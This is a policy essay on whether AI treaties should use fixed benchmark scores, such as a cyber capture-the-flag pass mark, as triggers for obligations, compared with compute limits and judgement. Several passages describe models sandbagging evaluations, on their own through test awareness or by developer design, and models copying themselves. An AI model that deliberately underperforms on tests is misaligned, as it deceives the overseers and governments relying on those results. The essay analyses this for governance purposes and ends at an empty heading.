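# Fixed Evaluation Scores as Treaty Triggers

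## What a score trigger is and why states might want one

A score trigger is a clause in a treaty on artificial intelligence under which a stated result on a named test automatically starts an obligation. Governments would agree in advance on a test of some dangerous ability and a threshold score. When a developer's model reached that score, the obligation would begin without any official having to find the model dangerous. The obligation might be to report the model, guard it more closely or stop training it.

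Score triggers are the strictest version of a more common rule, the capability threshold, which applies new duties or safeguards when a model reaches a level of ability described in words or numbers. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, has had such thresholds in its safety policy since September 2023. It describes them as if-then commitments, under which the company should bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, published the term "tripwires" for abilities that set off a burdensome response of this kind. Governments have begun to borrow the idea. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that a Finland–Norway call for a body that could convene states when a model crosses a threshold has signatories from 29 countries.

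Many of these thresholds are written descriptions rather than scores. Drafters who want a number can use training compute instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because operations are "relatively easy to define and measure". But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities and burden evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. Aviation regulators limit the risk itself. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites an American rule that allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion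 flight-hours. Nobody has the accident data to write such a rule for AI. A score trigger falls between these two approaches, using a number that is meant to track danger more closely than compute does.

### From a task to a score

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. For example, it might test whether a model could break into a hospital's records, regardless of whether the model would ever try.

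*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "capture the flag", a common task for measuring skill at cyberattack. Testers set up a computer with a weakness, such as a website with a badly built login form, and hide a short string of characters (the flag) where only an intruder could read it. The model gets a description of the target and some software tools. It has to probe the target, find the flaw, write code that exploits it and return the flag. A program then compares the string with the right answer, so nobody has to judge how well the model did.

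A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Testers have to make several choices to turn passes and fails into a single score. A model can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next, so they usually allow several attempts and then need a rule for combining the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that this rule affects what the test measures. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

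Suppose a treaty names a cyber test of 100 tasks and imposes a duty once a model solves 50. A model gets five attempts at each task. It solves 30 tasks every time, another 40 on two attempts out of five, and the last 30 never. If the score is the average success rate, it is 46 and the duty does not begin. If one success in five counts as solving a task, the same attempts give a score of 70 and the duty begins. If a task needs three successes, the score is 30. An attacker who can keep trying would presumably regard 70 as the relevant figure, but someone has to choose the scoring rule before the test begins.

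### The six elements of a trigger clause

Written out, the invented clause might read like this:

> If a model solves 50 or more of the 100 tasks in Annex A, in a test that the agency runs under the conditions in Annex B, its developer shall withhold the model from release and admit the agency's inspectors.

To write the score trigger, the drafters had to settle six things: the ability of concern, the test, the testing conditions, the score that activates it, who runs the test, and the duty that follows.

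The clause exists because of an ability it doesn't mention, here the ability to break into computer networks without expert human help. The named test stands in for that ability and never matches it exactly. The AI Security Institute acknowledges this. Even its hardest capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps together. The simulated networks it built to get closer to real attacks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. So a model might score 60 and fail against a well-guarded bank or, more worryingly, score 45 and be very good at chaining steps together.

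Testing conditions can change a score greatly. They include the model's tools, its number of attempts, its computing budget and whether its safeguards are on, since a model that refuses to attack anything will score zero whatever its skill. Much of this comes under elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the testers allowed each model only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task to keep results comparable over the years. They acknowledge that this cap understates what the models can do. On the simulated networks, they allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that performance would still improve beyond that. A threshold such as "50 solved" is therefore poorly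 defined unless it specifies the token limit.

A model can also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test, either because its developer designed it to or on its own. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, makes it possible for the model to sandbag on its own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may have this awareness without putting it into words.

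Drafters must also choose the score that sets off the trigger, and any choice will produce two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a trigger that fires for a model below the dangerous level, and a miss is one that fails to fire for a model above it. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 reduces misses but increases false alarms. The meaning of a score of 50 also depends on the tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from under a year for an apprentice to ten years or more for an expert. On apprentice tasks, success rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. On expert tasks, no model had succeeded before April 2025, and about a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent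 of the time. A treaty trigger set at 50 would have fired in 2025 on the apprentice tasks and by the spring of 2026 on the expert tasks.

Who runs the test matters because testers can disagree. According to Bello, researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by being able to copy themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. A treaty could leave the testing to developers, national institutes or an international agency. In each case, "test-setting body" here means whoever writes, holds, runs and revises the tests named in the treaty. No obvious candidate exists yet. China is not a member of the ten-member network, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning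 to emerge".

The duty a score triggers can be almost anything. In the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to commit a quarter of their computing power to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). This is nearly a pure score trigger, with a milder duty than a ban on release.

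### Leaving it to judgement

The alternative is for people to judge each model individually. The treaty would contain a phrase such as "capable of serious cyberattack without human help", and an international agency would decide which models meet it. The judges might be the secretariat, the agency's permanent professional staff, who would read test results, incident reports and the developer's documents and issue a finding. Or they might be the political council, where member states vote.

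A judge can consider evidence that a score leaves out. If a model scored 44 but broke into a real company's network last month, a judge can still conclude that it is dangerous. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses the related question of when a treaty's limits should loosen, and finds that conditions nobody can dispute tend to reflect the actual risk less accurately. In the scenario Finke works through, accuracy matters more than being beyond dispute. But Finke also sees why states would hesitate to let a council of experts decide. The experts might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from a given government, or be more cautious than the governments collectively, and a state that foresees this may not sign.

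Companies have already tried worded thresholds on themselves, with discouraging results. Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" because, when models approached a threshold, it could not tell whether they had passed it. In February 2026 it added that ruling out that a model had passed the threshold for automated AI research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April that a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading", maintained that the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to capture, and rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but if an agency did the same for one country's model, a rival government would be unlikely to trust its judgment.

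Anthropic's models already passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, but the company still could not say whether the risk was high. A score trigger would have settled whether a model had crossed the threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place.

### The case for a fixed score

The most obvious reason to want a score trigger is speed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length would more than double between sessions of a council that met twice a year. Slower, more careful studies can finish too late to be useful. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle its question about biology, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they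 finish. An automatically graded test might produce a result in days.

A fixed score is also predictable. A developer whose half-trained model solves 43 of the 100 tasks knows roughly what is coming and can prepare the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument for thresholds in general, adding that without them decisions about safety become more ad hoc. (The same developer also knows exactly how much room is left under the line, which is less reassuring.)

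For states that distrust each other, equal treatment may matter more than either. A score of fifty counts the same for an American laboratory as for a Chinese one. Each government has to trust only that the testers ran the test properly, not the other's intentions or a committee's judgment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the related point that evaluations of another country's systems could build trust that everyone is keeping to an agreement to move slowly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants a common yardstick between companies for similar reasons. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

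The last reason for a fixed score is to protect the secretariat's decisions from lobbying and favouritism. A finding that a model is dangerous could cost its developer billions, and the developer's government may well pay part of the secretariat's budget. Officials who had to judge whether a model was dangerous could be lobbied, or might quietly favour a particular state, but a score of 52 against a limit of 50 leaves them nothing to decide. Developers would still have an incentive to influence the result, and Finke expects companies to work hard at satisfying whatever condition a treaty sets, regardless of its intent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that developers could game a limit on perplexity, but think it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the metric is concrete.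 That comparison seems right, though it doesn't show that a perplexity limit would be hard to game.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, concludes roughly that Pachocki's yardstick can serve researchers well but would make a poor limit. A benchmark score has four problems of its own.

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Once every leading model solves 95 of the 100 tasks, they all exceed a threshold of 50, so the threshold gives no warning about the next model.

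Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model that could solve 40 of the 100 tasks without contamination would score about 52 and set off a false alarm if its training data included the answers to 20 of the 100.

Training toward the test means training a model on material that resembles the tested tasks, so that its score changes more than its underlying ability. Developers usually do this to raise a score, but a developer that wanted to stay under 50 could train a model to do badly on capture-the-flag puzzles while keeping most of its skill at real attacks.

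An elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the model could have reached with better elicitation. A model that scores 44 on a small computing budget might score 60 on a large one. If the treaty's trigger were set between those two scores, the recorded result would not activate it.

Someone has to retire stale tasks, keep new ones secret, and decide what counts as a fair attempt and how large the budget should be. Those decisions can raise a model's score from 46 to 70 without any change in the model. The official who reads the final score has no discretion left, as the clause intended, but it is unclear whether that discretion has disappeared or only moved to the people who write the test.

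## Choosing what to measure: the proposals so far

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and governments have published many proposals for duties that begin when AI reaches some level of danger. Nine bear most directly on score triggers: two draft treaties, the outline of a third, two schemes written mainly with companies in mind, a magazine commentary, a public appeal, and two statements signed by national leaders. None of the nine specifies a test and a score that would start a duty. Two contain firm numbers, all of which are limits on training compute. The forum proposal for companies to act at 205 points on Epoch AI's index is still the closest to a score trigger, but it isn't a treaty.

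A drafter therefore has no clause to copy. The proposals are still useful because they differ on what to measure and several explain why they don't specify a test.

### Pausing after a failed evaluation

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out what developers should do once a test finds something dangerous. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
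2. When a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety precautions.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet certain safety thresholds.

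The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests every developer's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett also leave open who writes and runs the tests. Developers, specialist organisations or academic centres could write them, and a different group could run them.

They don't settle when a model counts as failing, which they call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. A pause is so disruptive that the threshold should be very high, but a threshold that is too high will miss dangerous models. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but nobody has defined "sufficiently", which makes the statement easy to agree with.

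The term "similar" also needs a definition. Suppose one company's model solves 52 of the 100 cyber tasks and has to stop. Whether a rival's model that solves 47 must also stop depends on how similar the two are, perhaps in size, design or training data. Alaga and Schuett leave the measure of similarity to later research.

In 2023, the proposers had a good reason not to name a test, because they knew of no evaluations for exploiting software vulnerabilities or developing weapons. That reason no longer applies to cyberattacks, for which the British institute now has several years of scores, so later proposers must have had other reasons for not naming one.

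Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment describes commitments under which a developer without the required safeguards has to wait until they are ready. In his main example, the safeguards are required once an AI model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. This trigger describes an event in the world, and it is difficult to find a test that stands in for it.

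Karnofsky sets out a range of options. In the most informative, researchers would give people without expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. A laboratory could approximate it with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI adviser, see where the participants need help, and turn those moments into questions for a model. The cheapest option is to quiz the model on biology or chemistry, as most evaluations did in 2024.

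The quiz is strictly easier than the task people fear. A model that does badly on it probably can't guide a weapon-builder, but doing well doesn't show that a model can. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the same argument from the researcher Luca Righetti, who would start from evidence that could convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and work back towards a practical test. If a treaty based its threshold on a quiz, the duty would begin when the score stopped being reassuring, possibly well before the model was dangerous. Karnofsky deliberately accepts something like this because he wants a buffer, so that developers act when tests suggest that the capability is near.

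### Leaving the line to national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that is more specific than either scheme about who decides. National AI safety institutes set the compute threshold above which models need oversight, though the proposal gives no figure. The institutes audit those models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If they find that a model poses an "unacceptable risk", states must pause its development.

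Under an earlier version of this treaty, from 2024, the institutes would have judged when AI was too close to escaping human control. For example, developers might have had to show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002 per cent a year, a standard borrowed from nuclear reactors. No existing test yields such a figure. A benchmark can show that a model solved 46 tasks out of 100, but there is no accepted way to turn that into a one-in-50,000 chance of catastrophe.

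Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can shift test results considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every capability that might cause harm. This is a fair reason to prefer judgement to a score, but relying on judgement is difficult between rivals. An institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so governments would need to recognise each other's findings. The Chinese government would have to accept an American institute's view that an American model's risk was acceptable, with no agreed meaning of "acceptable" to check it against. A shared test would at least give the two governments something specific to argue about.

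### What national leaders have signed

The governments that have taken up the idea of a threshold have said even less about how to measure it. Finland and Norway launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, and the President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to consider founding a body that would write standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

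The signatories don't define these thresholds, choose a test or decide who would run it. They do specify that crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, which is about the mildest duty a trigger could impose. That makes the numerical threshold easier to set. A false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary meeting, so states could presumably accept a much rougher score here than in a clause that stops a company from releasing its model.

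Seven weeks later, on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced another joint statement. The Dutch government published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nine national leaders and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

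In the declaration's first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluation and risk management, with shared technical standards and tools. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with risks from growing autonomy and loss of control. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold benchmarking tools and test results.

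The declaration contains no capability threshold, named test or pass mark. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training, but the declaration doesn't mention any result that would oblige them to use one. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc reports, and on this point it is hard to disagree. The publishing commitment could still help a future drafter. A drafter choosing between 40 and 50 on a cyber test would want to know what current models score on it under the same conditions, and developers and institutes often report results that can't be compared.

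### Warning signs and red lines

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that governments should negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it may move. Because waiting until a model can copy itself or evade control would be too late, Wagman says states should agree on early warning indicators that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified development steps.

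Wagman's examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, unusual increases in computing use, and development practices that make it harder for humans to see what autonomous systems are doing. Only the biological and cyber capabilities are a natural subject for a benchmark like the 100-task cyber test. Attempts to manipulate evaluations concern what a model tends to do, while computing use and development practices concern what its developer does.

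Several of these indicators also measure speed. A rise from 15 tasks solved to 45 in six months by a company's models would look like sharp movement even though no model had reached 50. A clause about speed needs two scores from the same test under the same conditions. Wagman's brake also depends on whether capabilities are growing "faster than safeguards can keep up", so someone would have to measure the safeguards too, and no unit exists for that. Wagman gives no numbers for the indicators. Independent evaluators inside the companies could measure some of this, but Wagman doubts that this arrangement would satisfy a rival government.

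The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations General Assembly in 2025, asks for prohibitions instead of warning signs. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds. The campaign's French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

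The call names no test, and the organisers' examples show why a test could cover only part of what they want. Four of their eight suggested lines forbid ways of using AI: giving it authority over nuclear launches, letting weapons kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and passing AI off as a human. No capability evaluation could detect a breach of these, because a breach depends on what people do with the system. Three others involve abilities that testers could try to score: disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattack, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and self-replication. The last forbids systems that people cannot shut down if they lose control of them.

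A critic on the forum where the organisers discussed the call objected that almost none of these were red lines, in the sense of clearly identifiable thresholds after which governments take drastic action. Models improve steadily on tests of self-replication, with no natural point at which to say that they have crossed the line. The line on weapons of mass destruction had arguably been crossed already, and AI was already in use for mass surveillance. To make the point, the critic invented three deliberately terrible lines in the same style, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of "any substantial fraction of the population", and could find nothing in the call's wording that would exclude them.

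Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, responding on behalf of the call, conceded that there was a grey area but did not think this was a strong objection. Segerie argued that governments can create a threshold where no natural one exists. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft accept some small yearly chance of catastrophe, and having a figure matters more than whether it is ten times higher or lower. The call was only a first step, and a technical body could turn the lines into measurements and update them outside the treaty's text. Segerie also pointed to more precise lines that already exist, including one from OpenAI that refers to AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

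Segerie is right that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work, as speed limits do. But speed limits work because everyone agrees on how to measure speed, and the critic's complaint was partly that nobody had said what to measure. OpenAI's line is clearer about what to measure, but it confirms the danger only after the danger has lasted for months. On the call itself, the critic has the stronger argument. The World Economic Forum (2025) holds that an effective red line should ideally prohibit something "well-defined and measurable", and a phrase like "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" does not meet that standard until someone chooses a test. If a technical body chooses the test later, it will be deciding much of what the treaty prohibits.

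Two other groups have suggested where the missing measurements might come from. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) treats red lines as theoretical thresholds and proposes using reports of real incidents as evidence to identify, refine and enforce them. Incidents are more convincing than test scores, but they provide evidence only after something has gone wrong. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety instead put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their models won't cross a line, through rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An untested model could go on sale under the invented clause, because it has never scored 50, but under this proposal it could not be released until its developer had shown that it wouldn't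 cross a line.

### Why two draft treaties count operations

The two drafts with firm numbers avoid the problem of choosing a test by limiting training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) requires states to regulate AI systems trained with more than 10²¹ operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. The draft describes compute as an imperfect "proxy" for a model's capabilities and would have states review that proxy at least once a year. It also bans human-level AI outright but provides no test for recognising it. Benchmark performance appears only in an article on national law, as one of the criteria that countries remain free to use in their own rules.

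The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains its use of compute more fully in its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but it uses compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and because it wants to prevent dangerous models from being created. Once such a model exists, it argues, a treaty has to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which requires much more intrusive inspections.

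Their draft does use capability tests in two places. The treaty's technical body can pause a training run that shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour, though the draft doesn't set a score for "worrisome". It can also test models that developers trained within the limits, to learn whether the compute thresholds need to change. A test result could therefore change the thresholds for every developer, but it wouldn't automatically trigger a duty for the model tested.

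Compute limits are common in other proposals and in law. The table adds three that Scholefield and colleagues collected.

| Text | Training operations | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10²¹ | National safety rules apply |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the training |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban |
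| Proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | The model counts as posing "systemic risk" |
| Biden administration's executive order | 10²⁶ | Developers must report to the government |

The highest limit is 100,000 times the lowest. The strictest duties don't come with the highest limits. Two of the drafts would ban training at a hundredth of the level at which the American order only required a report. Those drafts reflect more worry about AI than the order does. Compute is easy to measure, but measuring it can't show which view is right, so people can still disagree about where the limit belongs.

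### Compute and capability scores compared

Training compute measures the resources used to build a model rather than what the model can do, so a compute limit can cover large but harmless models, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would let the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but this brings back some of the judgement that the number was supposed to replace. A cyber score is better targeted because it measures some of a model's capabilities directly, but it covers only cyberattack. A treaty that relied on scores would need a separate test for each danger it covered, and would miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for.

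Compute also becomes less informative over time. According to an estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the draft's limit. At that rate, a developer could train an equally able model a year later with 10²⁴ and stay within the law. This is why the drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms, a far more controversial measure than a cap on training. A capability score doesn't have this weakness, since solving 50 tasks is the same achievement however little computing power it took. (Tests go out of date in other ways.)

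The biggest advantage of measuring compute is that a treaty can forbid a training run before it starts. An inspector can estimate the total in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the developer will realistically achieve, and the length of the run. For example, the drafters calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their maximum speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

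A score isn't available until there is a model to test. Testers can examine half-trained versions, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require, but a model's score could rise from 38 to 55 between two tests. It could also rise after training, if someone finds a better way to prompt the model.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. The invented clause stops a developer from releasing a model, so a score that arrives before release is early enough. If the aim is to prevent the model from existing, even a perfect test comes too late. The two compute treaties were drafted out of fear that a sufficiently advanced model could escape human control, so it makes sense that they measure compute. Someone mainly worried about criminals buying access to a hacking tool has much less reason to make the same choice.

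Both measures can be evaded, but in different ways. To hide compute, a government has to hide chips, buildings and electricity use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates in its draft that intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A developer might therefore try to spread a large run across many small sites. It could also train an existing model further, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for that.

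The way operations are counted also leaves loopholes. Miotti and Wasil define an operation as a calculation on 32-bit numbers, but developers often train models with shorter numbers, which computers process faster. A company that used 16-bit numbers could argue that hardly any of its operations counted. The later draft closes this loophole by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total. Scholefield and colleagues note that people also disagree about whether to include the computing power used to improve a model after its main training, or to run it.

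A developer can evade a capability test by training the real model to sandbag (deliberately underperform) before handing it over, or by giving the testers poor tools. Neither requires a secret facility, and satellites and customs records won't reveal them. The evidence is inside the model and the company, so inspectors need much closer access than they would to count chips.

A treaty can use both measures, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty already combines compute with audits. The duty in the invented clause begins "if a model solves 50 or more of the 100 tasks", but the clause doesn't specify which models must be tested, and the agency can't test every model in the world. The drafters could fill this gap by requiring a test for any model trained with more than a stated number of operations. They would have to keep lowering that number as algorithms improved, or a small model capable of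 solving 60 tasks might never be tested.

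## Setting the number

A drafter who has chosen a test of 100 cyber tasks still has to explain why the duty begins at a score of 50 rather than 35 or 70. The answer is partly political, because governments have to decide how much danger they will tolerate. The rest should come from evidence about what a model with a given score can do outside the test. Few people have publicly tried to work this out, and they had to guess at many of the figures.

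### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what thresholds should look like and who should set them. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the results.

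Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56), and nearly as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments do so alone (−0.42).

Participants were much less sure whether thresholds should be numerical. On this question, 32 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. This is a little odd, since a number is usually the easiest thing for an outsider to check. Perhaps participants doubted that anyone could justify a particular number. They agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what would count as one. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, one respondent said of the chance of harm that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the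 probability". Participants were also unusually divided over whether capability thresholds should determine when development pauses, which is the sort of duty a strict treaty would impose.

Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that their survey may have implied that they were. The survey also predates the models that can do expert-level cyber tasks, so opinions may have shifted since.

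### Working back from expected harm

Segerie, who argued that a technical body could turn red lines into measurements, also proposed the project behind a detailed attempt to do it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, look for minimum thresholds that every company could share, along with a common way to measure them. Any company could still be stricter. For cyber and biological misuse, they start from the harm to expect in a year:

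> expected harm = attempted attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

They calculate this for each type of attack, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences. They then adjust the total for how easily attackers can get hold of the model. They assume, for example, that a model anyone can download does twice as much harm as one the public can use only through the developer's service.

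For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. They then suppose that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed, adding $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, public access to the model adds $67.9 billion.

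They use $1 billion in damage a year as a rough limit, a figure borrowed from a Californian law that treats a single incident causing that much damage as catastrophic. To keep damage below that limit, a developer's safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them.

In principle, this method turns a danger described in words into a number. Governments choose the harm they will accept, analysts work out what success rate would cause it, and the treaty uses that rate as its trigger score. But most of the $67.9 billion has little to do with the score. Nearly $50 billion comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, whereas the test that Anterola and colleagues chose is a simulated attack on a company's network. By their own figures, a publicly available model that never completed that attack would still add $49.9 billion of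 harm. That is about fifty times the $1 billion limit, so no score on the test corresponds to harm that low.

Anterola and colleagues describe the figures as their own illustrative assumptions, and their proposed threshold doesn't rely on the dollar calculation.

### The first success as a threshold

The threshold is based on how models perform on a simulated 32-step attack. The AI Security Institute has tracked successive models on this test. Anterola and colleagues chose it because it covers an attack from start to finish and leading models had not yet saturated it. They rejected Cybench, a popular capture-the-flag benchmark, because models already score about 93 per cent on it.

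No model had completed all 32 steps before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed them in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The proposed threshold is therefore any completion rate above zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Anterola and colleagues argue that a line between "never" and "sometimes" is harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5 per cent, because somebody would have to justify choosing that figure.

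Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed a shared threshold that April. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having crossed the cyber threshold in its own safety policy and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

But the rule still depends on a number, the number of attempts. To guard against a single lucky result, Anterola and colleagues say that the threshold is crossed only when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate (roughly the lowest true rate that fits the results) is above zero. The precaution does nothing, because one success in ten attempts already raises the bound to about 0.25 per cent. In practice, one success triggers the rule, so more attempts make triggering it more likely. A model that completes the attack 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of triggering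 the rule in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, but the proposal doesn't specify it.

### No number for biology

The same method produced no threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of stages, from planning to release, and multiply the chances of completing each stage. If an attacker has only a 1 in 1,000 chance at one of the laboratory stages, even perfect help with planning leaves the overall chance below 1 in 1,000. This is another reason a good score on a biology quiz doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

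The available results are mixed. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. Anthropic's trials measured how much a model improves the laboratory protocols that people write. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that the company had set in advance. Testers then judged the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so nobody can tell whether the true factor for Claude Opus 4.5 was below 2.

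Cyber analysts can at least correct their estimates against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to check a model against. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold can't be set until experts have estimated how much AI helps at the hardest stages. That seems right, so a drafter who wanted a biological score trigger today would have to make up the number.

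### Measuring speed instead of harm

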